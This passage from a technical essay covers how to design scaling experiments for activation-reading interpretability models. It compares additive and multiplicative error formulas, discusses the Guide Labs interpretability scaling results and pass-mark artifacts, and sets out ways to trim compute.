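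Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters for translation and summarization. On one translation task, the multiplicative formula predicted held-out results more accurately than the additive formula, with an average deviation of 0.0048 versus 0.0079. With LoRA, which most activation readers use, the two were about equal (0.0047 and 0.0045).

Under the additive formula, extra data reduces error by the same amount at every reader size, while under the multiplicative formula it reduces error more for smaller readers. O'Neill and colleagues tripled the data for Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and found that the gain depended mostly on the dataset rather than the model's size, which is closer to the additive prediction. But Meng and colleagues' larger describers gained more from extra data than their smaller ones, which neither formula predicts. The builders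 should therefore plot the gain from data at each size before they choose a formula.

Even a formula that fits well may predict badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the additive formula fits Hoffmann and colleagues' original data well, but that its predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the fitted runs. Zhang and colleagues fitted four model sizes and found large errors in some predictions for a fifth model, twice the size of the largest of the four. They blame the small number of sizes and, in one case, unstable pretraining of the largest model. O'Neill and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the safe minimum at about five sizes.

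The formula also has no upper limit, although an error rate can't exceed 1. With the constants in the invented example, it predicts an error rate of 1.56 for a reader with 100 million parameters. Fitting the reader's loss on the correct answers avoids this problem, but loss isn't a reliable way to compare model families. O'Neill and colleagues found that untrained Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but got worse scores from the judge.

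### The same kind of formula in the Guide Labs study

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the additive formula to interpretability, but not to activation readers. Guide Labs trains language models to be interpretable from the start. Each model's internal state is the sum of three parts: labelled concepts from a library of more than 33,000, concepts the model discovered during training, and a remainder.

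The company measured four properties: how accurately a model detects the labelled concepts, how well it separates them from the discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how closely the learned concepts match their human labels. It first fitted each property to training compute alone, then to parameters and training tokens as two separate variables. The compute-only fits explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models, and the two-variable fits explained 62% to 94%. The two-variable formula has two more adjustable constants, so it would probably fit better even if separating parameters from tokens added little.

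Detection and separation of concepts depended most on the number of parameters, while agreement with human labels depended more on data. Guide Labs tested the compute-only fits by using its smaller models to predict the properties of an 8B one. Three of the four predictions were close, and the 8B model did better than predicted on the fourth.

The Guide Labs fits are a company's own results about its own models. The parameters belong to the model under study, and the data is its pretraining text. No second model reads its activations, so the results can't show whether a reader's capability limits what it extracts. The models were also trained to be interpretable, so the benefits of size may not apply to ordinary target models. Still, the approach suggests fitting each kind of question separately when studying activation readers, because an average over several tasks could hide that some depend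 on size and others on data.

### What different results would mean

The next table lists patterns that a crossed experiment might produce. Each supports one limit, but something else could produce the same pattern.

| Result | Limit it supports | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from reader size level off, but more data lowers the error at every size | Training | The extra data taught the readers to guess better |
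| Larger readers of the same target do better, and more data no longer helps | Capability | The smaller readers had a poor learning rate or too small a LoRA add-on |
| Neither size nor data helps, and a probe does poorly too | Content | The labels are wrong, or the probe is too simple and every reader shares a training flaw |
| Neither size nor data helps, but a probe does well | Training | The probe detects something that only correlates with the answer |
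| Error depends on the target but hardly on the reader's size | Content | Some targets' activations are harder to translate |
| Larger readers of the same target do worse | Training | Larger readers give more specific answers, which the scoring penalises |
| Accuracy jumps at one size | Capability | The measure hides gradual improvement |

The controls rule out some of these alternatives. For instance, if extra data also improves the reader's answers when it receives no activations, the reader has probably become better at guessing. If a new injection method or objective lowers the error where more data did not, the plateau was due to the training recipe.

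A jump in accuracy is easy to misread because many tests have a pass mark. Suppose a description counts as correct only if it gets five independent details right. If readers of three sizes get each detail right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, they pass 3%, 17% and 59% of the tests. Accuracy on each detail improves steadily, but the pass rate jumps between the second and third sizes. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier research in which many apparent jumps in language models' abilities disappeared under smoother measures.

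The same pass mark can hide a reader's improvement. A reader that improves from 30% to 50% accuracy on each detail still passes only 3% of the tests, so its builders might conclude that models of that size can't do the task. Scoring each detail separately or measuring the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer would show the improvement.

### What to cut when compute is short

Karvonen and colleagues trained their 8B oracle on about a million examples in 10 GPU-hours. If GPU time rises in proportion to parameters and data, training one reader from each of the six dense Qwen3 models on the same examples would take about 75 GPU-hours. A full design could use three targets and three amounts of data (a million examples, a quarter of that and a sixteenth). Testing four learning rates for every combination of reader, target and amount of data, then running two more seeds at the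 best rate, would bring the total to about 1,800 GPU-hours. The controls and the comparison with full fine-tuning would add to this.

The least harmful way to reduce the total is to tune the learning rate only on the smallest dataset, which nearly halves it. The risk is small for LoRA, because the best rate in O'Neill and colleagues' results rose only slowly with the number of training tokens. On the same trend, a 16-fold increase in data would raise the best rate by a factor of about 1.6. For full fine-tuning the factor would be about 3, so the risk is greater.

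Using one target instead of three saves two-thirds of the compute. The builders can still separate the effects of capability and training for that target, but they can't tell whether the result applies to targets with richer activations.

Dropping the 32B reader saves more than half, but it removes the most informative result about a plateau. Keeping that reader and training it on only two of the three amounts of data would be better. Leaving out the middle amount at every size saves about a fifth. The builders could still see whether more data lowers the plateau, but couldn't estimate how much further the error would fall.

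With a constant learning rate, checkpoints from one long run can replace the shorter runs, which saves about a quarter of the training. But when O'Neill and colleagues used a constant rate on Qwen3-8B, at the best learning rate for LoRA, the loss was on average 0.045 nats higher than with a gradually falling rate. That gap is several times the difference they found between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

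Running one seed instead of three also saves compute, but it makes small differences between sizes impossible to interpret. A compromise is to run extra seeds only for the two largest readers, since the difference between them matters most for detecting a plateau.

If the experiment has to be made smaller, the text-only control and a second amount of data are the last things to cut. Without the control, the builders could mistake better guessing from the text for better reading of the activations. With only one amount of data, they would have just the first row of the invented example and could mistake its plateau at 0.30 for the limit of what any reader can extract.
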